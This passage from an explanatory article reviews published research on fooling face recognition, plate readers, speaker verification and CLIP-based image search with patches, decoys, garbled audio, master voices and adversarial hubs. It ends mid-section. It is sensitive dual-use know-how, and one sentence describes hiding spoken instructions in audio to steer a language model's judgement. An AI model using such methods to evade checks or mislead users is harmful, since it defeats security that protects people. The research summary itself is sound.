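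*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a single grey forehead patch designed to work for any wearer. The researchers developed it using only the similarity scores from ArcFace, a face matcher, then filmed ten people walking towards a camera indoors and outdoors. ArcFace misidentified the wearer in 63 to 72 percent of frames. FaceNet, an older matcher not used to develop the patch, misidentified the wearer in 92 to 99 percent.

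FaceNet's failures are weaker evidence for the attack than they seem, because just pasting a stranger's forehead onto each face in a digital test defeated FaceNet 68.2 percent of the time, compared with 5.7 percent for ArcFace. Kaznacheev and colleagues did not test a commercial system. Their attack can still produce false positives as a side effect, because a system that always names the most similar person will name someone else when it fails to recognize the wearer.

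Video makes impersonation easier, because one accepted frame may be enough. This is how a ghost that matched in 7.26 percent of frames succeeded in 27 percent of videos. Dodging is harder on video, because the dodger has to avoid recognition for as long as the camera can see them. If a system had a 65 percent chance of missing the wearer of the forehead patch in each frame, and the frames were independent, it would miss them in all of ten frames only about 1.3 percent of the time. Real frames are not independent, since a bad angle or poor light can last for several seconds, but a system that combines many frames should still recognise many of these wearers.

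### Decoy faces and number plates

Flooding can begin earlier, with the software that finds faces before the matcher compares them. In *HyperFace*, the artist Harvey describes a textile print, first presented in 2016, that contains false faces to draw the detector away from the real one. His earlier project, *CV Dazzle*, used bold patterns in 2010 to hide a face from detection software.

The print targets the Viola-Jones detector, which was then very widely used. This detector runs a series of increasingly complex tests on small windows of a picture, and reports a face only if a window passes every test. A decoy therefore has to pass them all, while a real face is hidden if it fails any one. Harvey built the false faces from the detector's idealised version of a face. If the software then keeps only the largest or highest-confidence detection, it may process a decoy instead of the wearer's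 face.

Harvey's evidence consists of example pictures in which the detector marks many faces on the fabric. For one picture, he set the detector to look for the smallest faces it could find, because the faces on the scarf were small. The pictures show that the decoys can work, but not how often they would work on a street. Harvey also says the print suits only this detector and is no longer useful as camouflage. It worked widely because so many systems shared the same detection profile, which is no longer true of detectors based on deep networks.

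Kate Rose, a hacker and fashion designer, applied the idea to automatic number plate readers. At the DEF CON security conference in 2019, she presented shirts, dresses and hoodies covered in imitation plates. She told The Irish Times, for *The fashion line designed to trick surveillance cameras*, that a friend had inspired the designs by remarking that the readers "already read in things like picket fences". One design spells out the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution in the style of an old California plate, according to Tom's Guide's *This Hacker Fools License Plate Readers with Fashion*.

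Rose tested modified plate images on commercial plate-reading services, and Security Systems News' *Discovered at DefCon 27* reports that the resulting fabrics register as authentic plates. These are false positives because the plates belong to no car, but people can see the plates too, and the software is reading the characters on them. Tests on images also don't establish how often a reader on a moving police car would record a pedestrian's shirt.

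Rose told TechTheLead that the clothes add junk data, which on a large scale could make the system less useful and more expensive to run. The effect depends heavily on how many wearers pass and how busy the road is. A reader can collect thousands of plates per minute, according to The Parallax's *A hacker's fall fashion line features faux license plates. Here's why*. If it records 2,000 real plates in a minute and each garment adds five false ones, about 44 wearers would have to pass every minute to make a tenth of the records false. On a quiet street with 30 cars a minute, one wearer would add 5 of the 35 records, or about 14 percent.

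### Watchlists and the cost of false alerts

A watchlist camera compares every passer-by with everyone on the list, so it produces false alerts even when nobody attacks it. If *M* people pass and the list contains *N* people, the expected number of passers-by who cause a false alert is

*M* × (1 − (1 − FMR)^*N*),

or approximately *M* × *N* × FMR when the result is small compared with *M*. The table applies this to a station with 50,000 passers-by a day, assuming one comparison per person on the list and two minutes for an operator to check each alert.

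| People on the list | FMR per comparison | False alerts per day | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 | 10 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 500 | about 17 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 4,800 | about 160 hours |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 5 | 10 minutes |

A system that compared several pictures of each passer-by would produce more false alerts, though not in proportion to the number of pictures.

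False alerts may greatly outnumber correct ones. At an FMR of 1 in 1,000,000, each person on the list causes an average of 0.05 false alerts a day, or about 18 a year. If that person walks past the camera once a year and the system recognises them, only about 1 in 19 of their alerts is correct. A longer list makes more work for the operator. The proportion of correct alerts stays the same if the new people are equally likely to pass by, but falls if they will probably never come near the station.

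The operator can set a stricter threshold, but the system will then miss more people on the list. Sharif and colleagues give an extreme example from their network for 143 people. At one threshold, it correctly accepted 92.01 percent of genuine pictures and wrongly accepted 0.4 percent of impostors. A threshold strict enough to eliminate the false acceptances cut the correct ones to 41.42 percent. Newer matchers probably lose fewer correct matches when the threshold is made stricter, but they still lose some.

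Impersonating someone on a camera's watchlist draws attention instead of gaining access, as impersonation at a locked door is meant to do. Sharif and colleagues suggest that an attacker might confuse the police by making cameras in several distant places report the same person. This would work only if the operators passed the alerts on, and an operator who compares the camera's picture with the one on the list might notice the mistake.

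Decoy faces would be an inefficient way to overwhelm the operator. With 1,000 people on the list and a false match rate of 1 in 1,000,000, each decoy has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an alert, if decoys match people on the list no more often than ordinary faces do. The cameras would have to detect 50,000 decoys to add 50 alerts to the day's total, although the extra comparisons might slow the system. A plate reader is easier to flood because it stores every plate it reads, whether or not the plate is on a list.

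A pattern that reliably impersonated someone on the watchlist would be far more effective, since 50 wearers could cause 50 alerts. The attackers would need to know who was on the list and have a pattern that worked on the system's matcher, or have one that matched many different people, as a master face does. If the operator responded to the false alerts by setting a stricter threshold, people on the list could pass unrecognised more easily.

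## Can noise or an artificial voice pass as a speaker?

The 2014 warning covered microphones as well as cameras, since an attacker might play white noise in place of a voice. Such an attack would target speaker verification, which decides whether a voice belongs to a particular person. Much of the evidence people cite for this risk comes instead from tests of speech recognition, which turns sound into words.

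An attack that works on speech recognition can fail completely on speaker recognition. A voice assistant that accepts commands from anyone only has to recognize the words, so a garbled "open the door" works whoever it sounds like. A bank that checks its callers' voices compares the sound with a stored template of the customer's voice, so even a garbled command that is transcribed perfectly gains nothing unless its embedding is also close to the template. Experiments with garbled commands can show that machines recognize speech in sounds that people take for noise, but not that noise can pass for a particular speaker.

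### What the machine keeps of a sound

Systems of both kinds usually begin by cutting the recording into frames of around 20 milliseconds and describing each frame with a few numbers, mostly measures of how strong the sound is at different frequencies. *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack on CMU Sphinx, a speech recogniser that reduces the 410 sound measurements in a frame to 13 numbers, so an enormous number of different frames produce the same 13.

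Many recognition systems discard some of the information in a sound. At each frequency, a frame has two components, *a* and *b*, but these systems keep only their combined strength, √(*a*² + *b*²). The pairs (3, 4), (5, 0) and (0, −5) all have a strength of 5, so the recogniser receives the same number for each. The three sounds still have different waveforms, and such differences can make speech rough and hard to follow.

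Fooling images exploit gaps in what a network has learned. In hidden voice attacks, however, preprocessing removes the difference between a clear command and a garbled one before the network receives the audio, so more training would not restore it. For this reason, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) argue in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* that making the networks more robust would not easily stop such attacks.

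Engineers modelled this first step partly on human hearing, though, so it tends to keep the parts of a sound that people rely on when listening. This limits the attacker, because whatever is left intact for the machine may also help a human listener.

### What listeners understood

Carlini and colleagues tested garbled commands on a Samsung Galaxy S4 and an iPhone 6, both using Google's speech recognition. They played the commands from loudspeakers about three metres away, over background noise, and paid people online to write down what they heard in the recordings. The table shows the percentage of times the phones and the people got each command right.

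| Command | Phones, normal speech | Phones, garbled | People, normal speech | People, garbled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90 | 95 | 89 | 22 |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75 | 45 | 69 | 24 |
| "Call 911" | 90 | 40 | 87 | 94 |

Only "OK Google" worked as an attacker would want. The garbled "call 911" failed because people understood it more often than the phones did, and more often than they understood the normal version. Before the test, the researchers had thought it unintelligible. They say it is hard to judge a recording when you already know what it says, and suggest that Americans may also recognise that phrase quickly. The phones stopped recognising commands from more than 3.5 metres away.

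The same team used full knowledge of CMU Sphinx to make commands that were much harder for people to understand. Sphinx recognised one of them in 82 of 100 plays through a loudspeaker half a metre away in a quiet room. Only one of 377 transcriptions by listeners had the right meaning, and three quarters did not share a single word with the command. In another test, Carlini and colleagues placed a garbled phrase between two phrases of ordinary speech. Only 24 percent of listeners tried to transcribe it, and the team concluded that most had not taken it for speech.

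But writing down a whole sentence is a demanding test. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, made new clips with the same method and gave listeners easier tasks, each with two possible answers, so random guessing would be right half the time. They recruited 100 people for each of five experiments.

If listeners knew the answer in a share *q* of the trials and guessed in the rest, they would be right in a share *q* + (1 − *q*)/2 of all trials, so *q* is twice the share of correct answers, minus 1. The last column of the table shows *q* for each result.

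| Task | Correct (%) | Answer known, if the rest were guesses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out the speech from the same clip played backwards | 70.6 | 41 |
| Say whether a single clip is speech | 62.2 | 24 |
| Choose the next word of a familiar phrase | 67.6 | 35 |
| The same, after one play and with no hint beforehand | 69.8 | 40 |
| Choose the answer to a spoken sum, such as six minus two | 64.6 | 29 |

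The sums are the best test of understanding, because a listener who mishears one word will usually get the answer wrong. People seem to have understood a good part of some clips that the earlier test had classed as unintelligible, which contradicts the claim that the commands mean nothing to people. But these listeners knew that every clip might contain a message and could replay most of them, and the two tasks with familiar phrases used the 20 phrases that people had found easiest to identify as speech. Someone who hears a burst of noise in the kitchen has none of these advantages, so the results don't show that a bystander would understand a command.

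CMU Sphinx is also an older system that uses statistical models rather than a neural network, so its failures are only indirect evidence about the deep networks that the 2014 warning was about.

### Twelve systems, and a retest

Abdullah and colleagues extended the attack to 12 systems, seven of them proprietary. Ten were speech recognisers, including services from Google, Microsoft and IBM, and the other two identified speakers. The researchers used no knowledge of the networks and altered only the parts of the audio they expected the first processing step to discard. They found garbled recordings that worked on every system, and they needed fewer than ten queries for the proprietary systems.

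They then played recordings through a loudspeaker about 30 centimetres from a microphone and fed the microphone's output to seven of the recognisers. These transcribed 35 of 39 recordings correctly, though the researchers had to use less distorted versions for one system. They also ran a standard speech detector, which separates speech from background noise, on 36 of the garbled files. It detected speech in all of them, so a simple check for the presence of speech would not have stopped the attack.

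They did not test whether people could understand the recordings. They argued from research on hearing that the alterations make speech unintelligible, and objected that online listening tests leave too many factors uncontrolled, such as the listener's age, first language and headphones. Those are fair reasons to doubt a precise percentage from such a test. But the "call 911" result shows how wrong researchers can be about their own recordings, so the claim that people hear these as noise remains unproven.

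The attacks did much worse against consumer devices a few years later. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks*, recreated both attacks and sent ten recordings of each kind to cloud transcription services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft. They also played the recordings from half a metre away to the voice assistants Google Home, Amazon Echo, Siri, Samsung's Bixby and Microsoft's Cortana. The last column of the table is a computed index of speech intelligibility, where higher means clearer.

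| Garbled recordings | Cloud services, sent as files | Assistants, through a loudspeaker | Intelligibility index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 method | 28 of 30 | 4 of 50 | 0.57 |
| 2019 method, most successful alteration | 27 of 30 | 7 of 50 | 0.42 |
| 2019 method, second alteration | 17 of 30 | 4 of 50 | not given |
| 2019 method, those two combined | 6 of 30 | 0 of 50 | not given |
| 2019 method, third alteration | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 | 0.06 |

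No assistant accepted more than 3 of 10 recordings of any kind, and Siri and Bixby accepted none. None of the recognisers correctly transcribed a garbled wake-up phrase such as "OK Google", which was the most successful command in 2016. An attacker has to wake the assistant before giving it further commands.

The cloud services still transcribed most of the files, so the assistants' resistance may owe more to the devices and the sound's passage through the air than to better word recognition. Wang and colleagues point out that sound loses quality between loudspeaker and microphone, and that makers set assistants to ignore noisy sound so that they don't wake by accident.

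Another difficulty for the attacker is that recordings that fool systems more often may also be easier for people to understand. The recordings with the lowest score on the intelligibility index, 0.06, fooled nothing, while the two kinds that fooled the cloud services most often scored 0.42 and 0.57. Wang and colleagues think people might make out some of the commands in recordings that score above 0.5. They did not play the recordings to listeners, but the scores fit what Lepori and Firestone found with people.

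### Sounds accepted as a person

The experiment that most closely matches the warning was published two years before it. In *On the vulnerability of automatic speaker recognition to spoofing attacks*, Alegre, Vipperla and colleagues (2012) played artificial, tone-like signals to two speaker-verification systems, which scored the signals higher than genuine customers' voices.

They report the effect as a change in the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of impostors accepted equals the share of genuine users rejected. The artificial signals raised it from 8.5 to 77.3 percent on one system and from 4.8 to 64.3 percent on the other. At its new threshold, the first system would accept 77.3 percent of the signals and reject 77.3 percent of genuine attempts. Random scoring would give an equal error rate of 50 percent, so both systems did worse than chance.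 Raising the threshold would not help, because it would reject the genuine users before it stopped the signals.

How these systems scored sound may explain the result. The first used a Gaussian mixture model, a statistical description of the sounds a person makes. Systems of that type typically score each frame of audio separately and average the scores. Suppose four frames of a customer's real speech score 3, 1, 0 and 2, an average of 1.5. Nobody talks in a steady tone, but one that resembled the customer's most distinctive frame throughout would average 3.

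Both systems predate the deep networks that later became standard in speaker verification. Alegre and colleagues also say that some of the countermeasures needed are trivial. Even a crude check that the sound varies as speech does might reject a steady tone. The experiment shows that sounds unlike speech could fool a speaker-verification system, but it did not test a modern one.

Abdullah and colleagues attacked two newer commercial speaker-recognition services, both from Microsoft. One picked a speaker out of a group of 16 people, and the other checked a claimed identity and required a set phrase. The researchers garbled recordings of six people for each service, and the services attributed every garbled recording to the right person.

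If people hear these recordings as noise, the recordings count as fooling patterns. But the attacker has to start with a recording of the victim that the service would already accept. Garbling it hides from bystanders that someone is playing the victim's voice but doesn't help the attacker get in, so the attack is a disguised replay. The researchers tested it on these two services only by sending files.

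### Master voices

An attacker without a recording of the victim could try a master voice, the spoken counterpart of a master fingerprint or face. In a first version of the attack, on a single network, VGGVox, master voices matched on average 20 percent of female and 10 percent of male speakers in a population not used to make them. Marras, Korus and colleagues (2022), in *Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification*, improved the method and tried it on four networks. They used recordings of 1,000 people to make the voices and recordings of another 1,000 to test them, and enrolled each person with the average embedding of ten recordings.

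With VGGVox's threshold set for a false match rate of 1 percent, the new master voices matched 69 percent of women and 38 percent of men. The unaltered recordings the attack started from had matched 2.4 percent of women and 0.4 percent of men. The researchers could not explain why women were so much more vulnerable. Men made up 64 percent of the speakers used for training, but other studies had found that such an imbalance has little effect on error rates.

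The next table compares the four networks for women only. It uses a somewhat looser threshold, which gave a false match rate of 1 percent between single recordings but let ordinary voices match more people when the system averaged ten recordings. The last two columns come from a simulation of a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone. All figures are percentages of people matched.

| Network | Ordinary voice, as a file | Master voice, as a file | Master voice, simulated playback | Master voice made to survive playback, simulated playback |
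|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet 50 | 2.5 | 35.7 | 4.8 | 33.0 |
| Thin ResNet | 4.6 | 68.6 | 7.1 | 51.9 |
| VGGVox | 4.7 | 89.6 | 9.3 | 39.2 |
| X-vector | 3.5 | 73.3 | 1.6 | not tested |

These master voices are real recordings with added noise. Where the noise is audible at all, Marras and colleagues describe it as a hiss that leaves both the words and the apparent identity of the speaker unchanged, so a bystander would hear a stranger talking. The noise works only on the network it was made for. On the other three networks, these master voices matched between 2.7 and 9 percent of women, little more than ordinary voices did.

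The researchers made a second type of sample with voice-cloning software, by searching for a speaker's voice instead of adding noise to a recording. These samples contained no obvious artificial noise and transferred better to other networks. Voices made for VGGVox matched 27.4 percent of women on that network, 14.1 percent on Thin ResNet and 10.8 percent on ResNet 50. The starting voices had matched between 2.9 and 4.4 percent on these networks. But voices made for the x-vector network matched 72.5 percent of women there and no more than 7.6 percent on any other network. The software can also use these voices to produce any phrase a system requires.

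The test systems that gave a match rate of 69 percent were less accurate than a bank would want on its telephone line, where such a rate would be alarming. They used clips of about two and a half seconds, and at a false match rate of 1 percent they rejected between 19 and 29 percent of genuine attempts. A false match rate of 1 percent is also far above NIST's limit for login systems, and the researchers tested nothing stricter. Artificial fingerprints matched far fewer people at strict settings. Master voices might too, but we can't tell by how much from the results at 1 percent.

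### What playback costs

The fall from 89.6 to 9.3 percent on VGGVox shows how much less effective an attack can become when it is played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone. The loudspeaker cannot reproduce very sudden changes in the signal, the room adds echoes, and the microphone adds its own distortion.

Echoes do the most harm to fine detail. If a sound consists of the values 1, −1, 1, −1, and each value returns one step later as an echo at half strength, the microphone picks up 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5. After the first step, the pattern has lost half its strength. With the same echo, a steady sound of 1, 1, 1, 1 becomes 1, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and gets stronger. Rooms produce many echoes with different delays, but these always put a pattern that depends on exact, rapid changes at risk.

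Attackers can allow for this, but doing so has drawbacks. Carlini and colleagues needed 32 hours to adapt one command to a loudspeaker, and Abdullah and colleagues say the result works only on that loudspeaker. Including simulated playback in the search for master voices brought the share of women they matched back up to between 33 and 52 percent, but it also made the added noise louder. Marras and colleagues say they still need to test the attack through real loudspeakers.

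Louder noise also causes problems, as Wang and colleagues found when they tested FakeBob, another attack on speaker verification. FakeBob adds noise to one person's voice so that a system accepts it as someone else's. The researchers made ten samples for each of two older types of network. When sent as files, with the voice about 100 times as powerful as the noise, all the samples fooled the networks they were made for. For playback through the air, the researchers made the noise about as powerful as the voice. None of the samples then passed SpeechBrain, a newer open-source system, or the speaker checks of Google's assistant, Siri or Bixby.

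Ten failures out of ten would still be fairly likely if the true success rate were 10 or 20 percent, so the test doesn't prove these products immune. But a second experiment helps explain the failures. The researchers played the devices recordings of their owners' wake-up phrases with white noise added. With the voice about three times as powerful as the noise, Google's assistant still responded to 70 percent of the phrases, Siri to 20 percent and Bixby to none. Noise loud enough to carry across the room may therefore stop a device from responding even to its owner. White noise alone would presumably do even worse, especially on devices that also wait for a particular phrase.

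An attacker who sends sound straight into a telephone call avoids the loudspeaker and the room, but Wang and colleagues mention distortion, lost data and delays on the line. A conventional call also carries almost nothing above about 3,400 hertz. The recordings in the master-voice experiments can contain frequencies up to 8,000 hertz, and almost none of the added noise above the telephone limit would reach the bank. Marras and colleagues did not simulate a telephone line, so it is unknown how many of their master voices would work over one.

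### Commercial systems today

Against a real product, copying the victim's voice is a more promising attack than adding noise. In the 2023 tests, clones made from a short sample never woke Siri or Bixby, but the best cloning method, which needed many samples of the victim's speech, succeeded up to half the time. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) finds the same difference between noise and cloning across 86 studies, from a search that runs to March 2026. Added noise works well when the attacker has full access to the network, but it often fails when played through the air. Cloned voices need no such access and regularly fool machines and people. Criminals already use them in fraud.

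Kamel and colleagues also describe a new design that could make something like the hidden command possible again. Some experimental systems pass the sound to a language model, which judges in words whether two recordings come from the same person. An attacker might hide spoken instructions in the audio that steer the model's judgement but seem harmless to a listener. According to the survey, researchers have only begun to study this risk.

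None of these experiments shows a modern speaker-verification product accepting noise as a person's voice. The tone-like signals of 2012 fooled systems of an older design, and the garbled recordings that Microsoft's services accepted in 2019 contained the victim's own voice. The master voices worked without a recording of the victim or knowledge of who the victim was, but they sounded like people and the researchers tried them only on research networks. An attacker who knows a network's internals might well be able to find a meaningless sound that matches a chosen person's template, since similar searches have succeeded on image models. To work on a phone or a bank's telephone line, the sound would also have to fool a network the attacker does not know, remain effective after playback or transmission, and often contain the right words.

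## Can a hidden pattern change what an image search engine returns?

An image search engine takes in pictures as files, so an attacker doesn't have to deal with a loudspeaker, camera or liveness check. A hypothetical example in the 2014 warning was a search engine that misjudges the topic of a web page because of the page's background pattern.

Older image search systems compared colours and simple visual features, or relied on tags and captions people had attached to the pictures. Many newer ones use a network such as CLIP to turn every picture in their collection into an embedding. When someone types a query or uploads a picture, the network turns that into an embedding too, and the system ranks the pictures by how similar their embeddings are to it.

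### Something always comes first

Suppose again that embeddings are compass directions, and that the similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them. A shop's collection contains three pictures of bicycles and one of a watch. The search "bicycle" has an embedding at 0 degrees, and the search "sofa" has one at 200 degrees.

| Picture | Direction | Similarity to "bicycle" | Similarity to "sofa" |
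|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle A | 20° | 0.94 | −1.00 |
| Bicycle B | 35° | 0.82 | −0.97 |
| Bicycle C | 50° | 0.64 | −0.87 |
| Watch | 80° | 0.17 | −0.50 |
| Watch, after alteration | 15° | 0.97 | −1.00 |

The watch originally comes last in a search for bicycles, but it comes first if its seller alters the picture so that the embedding moves to 15 degrees.

The shop has no sofas, but a search for one still returns the unaltered watch first, because the bicycles score even lower. A phone would reject all four pictures, since none reaches its threshold. A search engine could also hide results below a minimum score, but this would not stop an attacker whose picture scores higher than the genuine results.

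### Altering the product or the query

Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*, distinguish between altering a picture in the collection and altering the query. (The lead author is not the Zhou of *PrintListener*.) A seller who alters a product photograph can affect everyone who searches the shop. An altered query affects only that one search, so an attacker who wants to mislead other people has to intercept their pictures before they reach the search engine. The paper's example is a malicious advertising company.

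The researchers tested both attacks on a network they had trained with eBay product photographs, using about 60,500 test pictures. For a randomly chosen query, an unaltered picture ranked halfway down the results on average. The smallest alteration they tried moved it into about the first 30 places. But when they altered a picture to match ten random queries at once, it ranked 2.6 percent of the way down on average, at around place 1,570, which is too low for any shopper to see it.

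Pictures could move down just as easily. One picture fell from the top 2 percent for a query almost to the bottom of the list. The "safe search" filters that Yosinski mentioned in 2015 might miss a picture altered in this way if they used the same kind of embedding, though the researchers tested only rankings.

Altering the query was less effective, partly because the researchers also required the other results to remain sensible. It raised one chosen product from halfway down the ranking to 4.8 percent of the way down.

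The researchers then retrained the network to keep the embeddings of altered pictures close to those of the originals. With the smallest alteration, a picture now rose only to a position 7.5 percent of the way down the list, but a larger alteration still brought it almost to the top. The retrained network was also less accurate in ordinary searches, where a correct product came first 46.4 percent of the time, compared with 63.1 percent before.

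### Bing and JD in 2021

In 2021, two teams altered pictures used as queries on live search services. In *QAIR*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) attacked Bing Visual Search, which finds pictures similar to one the user uploads. They counted an attack as successful if the top results for the altered picture included none of the top results for the original. They succeeded with 98 percent of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and needed an average of 33 searches for each.

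The search engine returned a list of pictures without scores, so the researchers measured their progress by how many of the original results remained in the list and how high they ranked. They also trained their own network on the results of earlier searches to imitate the target's rankings, and used it to choose promising alterations. They acknowledge that the attack may fail if the collection contains many relevant pictures, because other relevant ones would replace the few that were pushed out.

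Searches using the altered photographs returned irrelevant results, but the attack did not make any particular picture appear in other users' results. It would mainly help someone who wants a search to fail. The paper's example is a person who has copied a protected graphic design and needs to get it past a service that searches for similar designs. This use resembles dodging a face recognition system more than impersonating someone.

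Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking*, altered a query image to try to keep the top products on the results page but in an order the researchers chose. Their main target was JD SnapShop, a service from the Chinese retailer JD that finds products similar to an uploaded picture. In one example, they used 200 searches with a picture of traditional Chinese clothing as they tried to keep product A first and reverse the order of the next four.

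| Product | Similarity score, original query | Place among the five | Similarity score, altered query | Place among the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7132 | 1 | 0.6960 | 1 |
| B | 0.6336 | 2 | 0.5724 | 5 |
| C | 0.6079 | 3 | 0.5763 | 4 |
| D | 0.5726 | 4 | 0.5827 | 3 |
| E | 0.5700 | 5 | 0.5898 | 2 |

After the alteration, products B to E have scores within 0.02 of one another. Small shifts are enough to reorder products with nearly equal scores for similarity to the query.

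The attack did not always work this well. The researchers measured its success by the share of product pairs that appeared in the intended order. An unaltered query would score 50 percent on average. With 100 searches per picture on Bing's service, the attack got 73 percent of pairs right among five products, 58 percent among ten and 50 percent among 25. On JD's service, it got 59 percent right among ten products and 52 percent among 25. Some orders are impossible because of where the products' embeddings lie, and larger alterations tended to push the chosen products off the page.

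To use this attack against a competitor, a business would have to persuade shoppers to search with its altered pictures. Zhou, Wang and colleagues suggest publishing the pictures on fraudulent web pages. This is an indirect way to gain a few places in the search results, and it would affect only shoppers who used those pictures.

### One picture for many searches

In the attack closest to the original warning, an attacker adds a fooling pattern to the search engine's collection. Freiberger and colleagues proposed this use for CLIPMasterPrints, images that each scored higher than famous paintings as a match for the paintings' own titles. They suggest that an attacker could use them to crowd out pictures on a censored topic, advertise one product to people searching for other brands, or fill the results with nonsense. They tested the images on CLIP and similar networks, but not on a search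 engine.

The fooling images were of three kinds. The first is a meaningless pattern, found by using the network's internals. The second comes from an evolutionary search that uses part of an image generator and needs only CLIP's scores. The third is an altered version of an existing picture, which people can still recognise despite some unnatural patterns. In the test with paintings, the three kinds scored about 0.55, 0.33 and 0.46 respectively, all higher than the paintings.

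The next test used 25 ImageNet labels and 50 photographs for each. The table gives the percentage of these photographs that each fooling image outscored. It also gives the average for the 975 labels the images were not designed to match.

| Fooling image | Access needed | 25 chosen labels | 975 other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless pattern | internals | 99.92 | 87.3 |
| Image from a generator | scores | 97.92 | 74.02 |
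| Altered picture | internals | 99.76 | 88.63 |

The meaningless pattern outscored all but one of the 1,250 photographs, so it would have come first in a search for at least 24 of the 25 labels. It also scored well for labels it was not designed for, probably because many ImageNet labels are related. When Freiberger and colleagues designed an image to match half the subtypes of "dog", it scored almost as highly for the other half.

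However, a high percentage does not guarantee a high rank in a large collection. If the pattern outscores 87.3 percent of the pictures for a label, about 6 pictures will rank above it when the label has 50, and about 1,270 when it has 10,000. An attacker would have to design an image for the searches they want to affect, and even then a larger collection is more likely to contain genuine pictures that score higher.

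#### The modality gap

A meaningless pattern can match the title "Mona Lisa" better than the painting itself does. Freiberger and colleagues attribute this to the modality gap, the separation between CLIP's regions for pictures and for text.

A simplified model shows how the gap could have this effect. Suppose one coordinate of an embedding records only whether the input is a picture or a text, and the remaining coordinates record what it is about. For a text, the first coordinate is 0.59. For a picture, it is −0.59. The part that records the subject has length 0.81, so every embedding has length 1. A picture and its correct caption agree completely on the subject, but their cosine similarity is only

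0.81² − 0.59² ≈ 0.3.

This is roughly the similarity CLIP gives a painting and its title. Now suppose an attacker finds an input whose embedding lies outside the picture region and points along the first coordinate, towards the text. The input depicts nothing, but its similarity to every caption is 0.59, which is higher than any correct picture's and close to the 0.55 that the meaningless pattern scored. CLIP's real embeddings are less orderly than this model's. In the model, pictures and unrelated captions would score about −0.35, whereas the real scores for paintings and the wrong titles were mostly between 0.05 and 0.2.

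The results of narrowing the gap support this explanation. Freiberger and colleagues halved the distance between the centres of the two regions. In the simplified model, this raises the score of a correct pair to 0.76 and lowers that of the attacker's input to 0.34. In their experiment, existing fooling images of all three kinds then outscored hardly any photographs. But even the weakest of the images designed for the altered network outscored 38.64 percent of photographs, so narrowing the gap this far does not stop an attacker who knows about the change.

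They also trained a separate network to recognise fooling images made by altering pictures. Half of its test images were fooling images, and it classified 99.01 percent of the test set correctly. Fooling images would be much rarer in a real collection. If one picture in a million were a fooling image and the detector wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each fooling image. Like the classifiers retrained on fooling images, the detector might miss fooling images made by another method.

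### Making a hub from any picture

Some pictures come up in too many searches even when nobody is attacking the system. Researchers call such items hubs, and they are a known problem in music recommendation and other kinds of search. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, showed how an attacker can deliberately turn any picture or sound, such as an advertisement, into a hub. The attacker alters the picture or sound slightly so that its embedding moves towards the average embedding of a sample of queries. The attacker doesn't need to know what else is in the collection.

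Their main test used MS COCO, a standard collection of photographs with written descriptions. They made a hub using only 100 of 25,000 captions, put it among 5,000 photographs, and searched with all 25,000 captions. With ImageBind, a network that handles pictures, text and sound, one deliberate hub came first in 21,136 searches, while the most frequent natural hub came first in 102.

The table shows the average results for 100 such hubs and for similar tests with sounds and with pictures of birds. The figures are percentages of searches.

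| Search | Items in the collection | Network | Correct item first, before the attack | Hub first | Hub in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to picture | 5,000 | ImageBind | 48.4 | 85.1 | 99.0 |
| Text to picture | 5,000 | OpenCLIP, transformer | 48.5 | 84.4 | 98.9 |
| Text to picture | 5,000 | OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 28.3 | 97.6 | 99.7 |
| Text to picture | 5,000 | AudioCLIP | 18.8 | 62.0 | 87.5 |
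| Text to sound | 816 | ImageBind | 10.6 | 52.2 | 81.3 |
| Text to sound | 816 | AudioCLIP | 6.2 | 58.0 | 85.8 |
| Picture to picture | 200 | ImageBind | 59.2 | 5.5 | 87.7 |
| Picture to picture | 200 | OpenCLIP, transformer | 59.5 | 4.1 | 90.7 |

A single hub takes up only one place in the results. With ImageBind, the correct photograph came first in 10.9 percent of text searches, down from 48.4 percent, but it was still in the top ten in 79.8 percent, down from 81.0 percent. An attacker would need to add several hubs to hide the genuine results.

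Hubs were much less successful when the query was also a picture. In the test with the smallest difference, a deliberate hub came first only 1.9 times as often as the most frequent natural hub. The top-ten figures for these searches are high partly because the collection had only 200 pictures, so a picture chosen at random would be in the top ten 5 percent of the time. In a collection of millions, most of the hubs that ranked tenth here would rank far lower.

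#### Why text searches are easier to capture

Zhang and colleagues also point to the modality gap, and their measurements show how it helps a hub. On ImageBind, two random captions have an average similarity of 0.219, so captions must crowd around a common direction. If *n* captions have embeddings *q*₁, …, *q*ₙ of length 1 and their average is *c*, then

|*c*|² = the average of *q*ᵢ · *q*ⱼ over all pairs,

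and the captions' average similarity to the direction of *c* is |*c*|. With many captions, that comes to about √0.219, or 0.47. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.454.

A photograph's average similarity to its own caption was only 0.311. An altered photograph can beat that without exactly reaching the common direction, and the altered photographs averaged 0.392. The same position helps less when the query is a picture, because the altered photograph then competes with other pictures in the same region as the query, and a close match can score much higher.

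An attacker can use a picture that people recognise and may want to click on. This is more useful for selling something than the meaningless pattern of the 2014 warning, which would gain the attacker little here. The hub came first in 85.1 percent of searches, and in 91.5 percent when the researchers allowed four times as much alteration. With half the alteration, it still came first in 62.8 percent.

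#### Hubs for one topic

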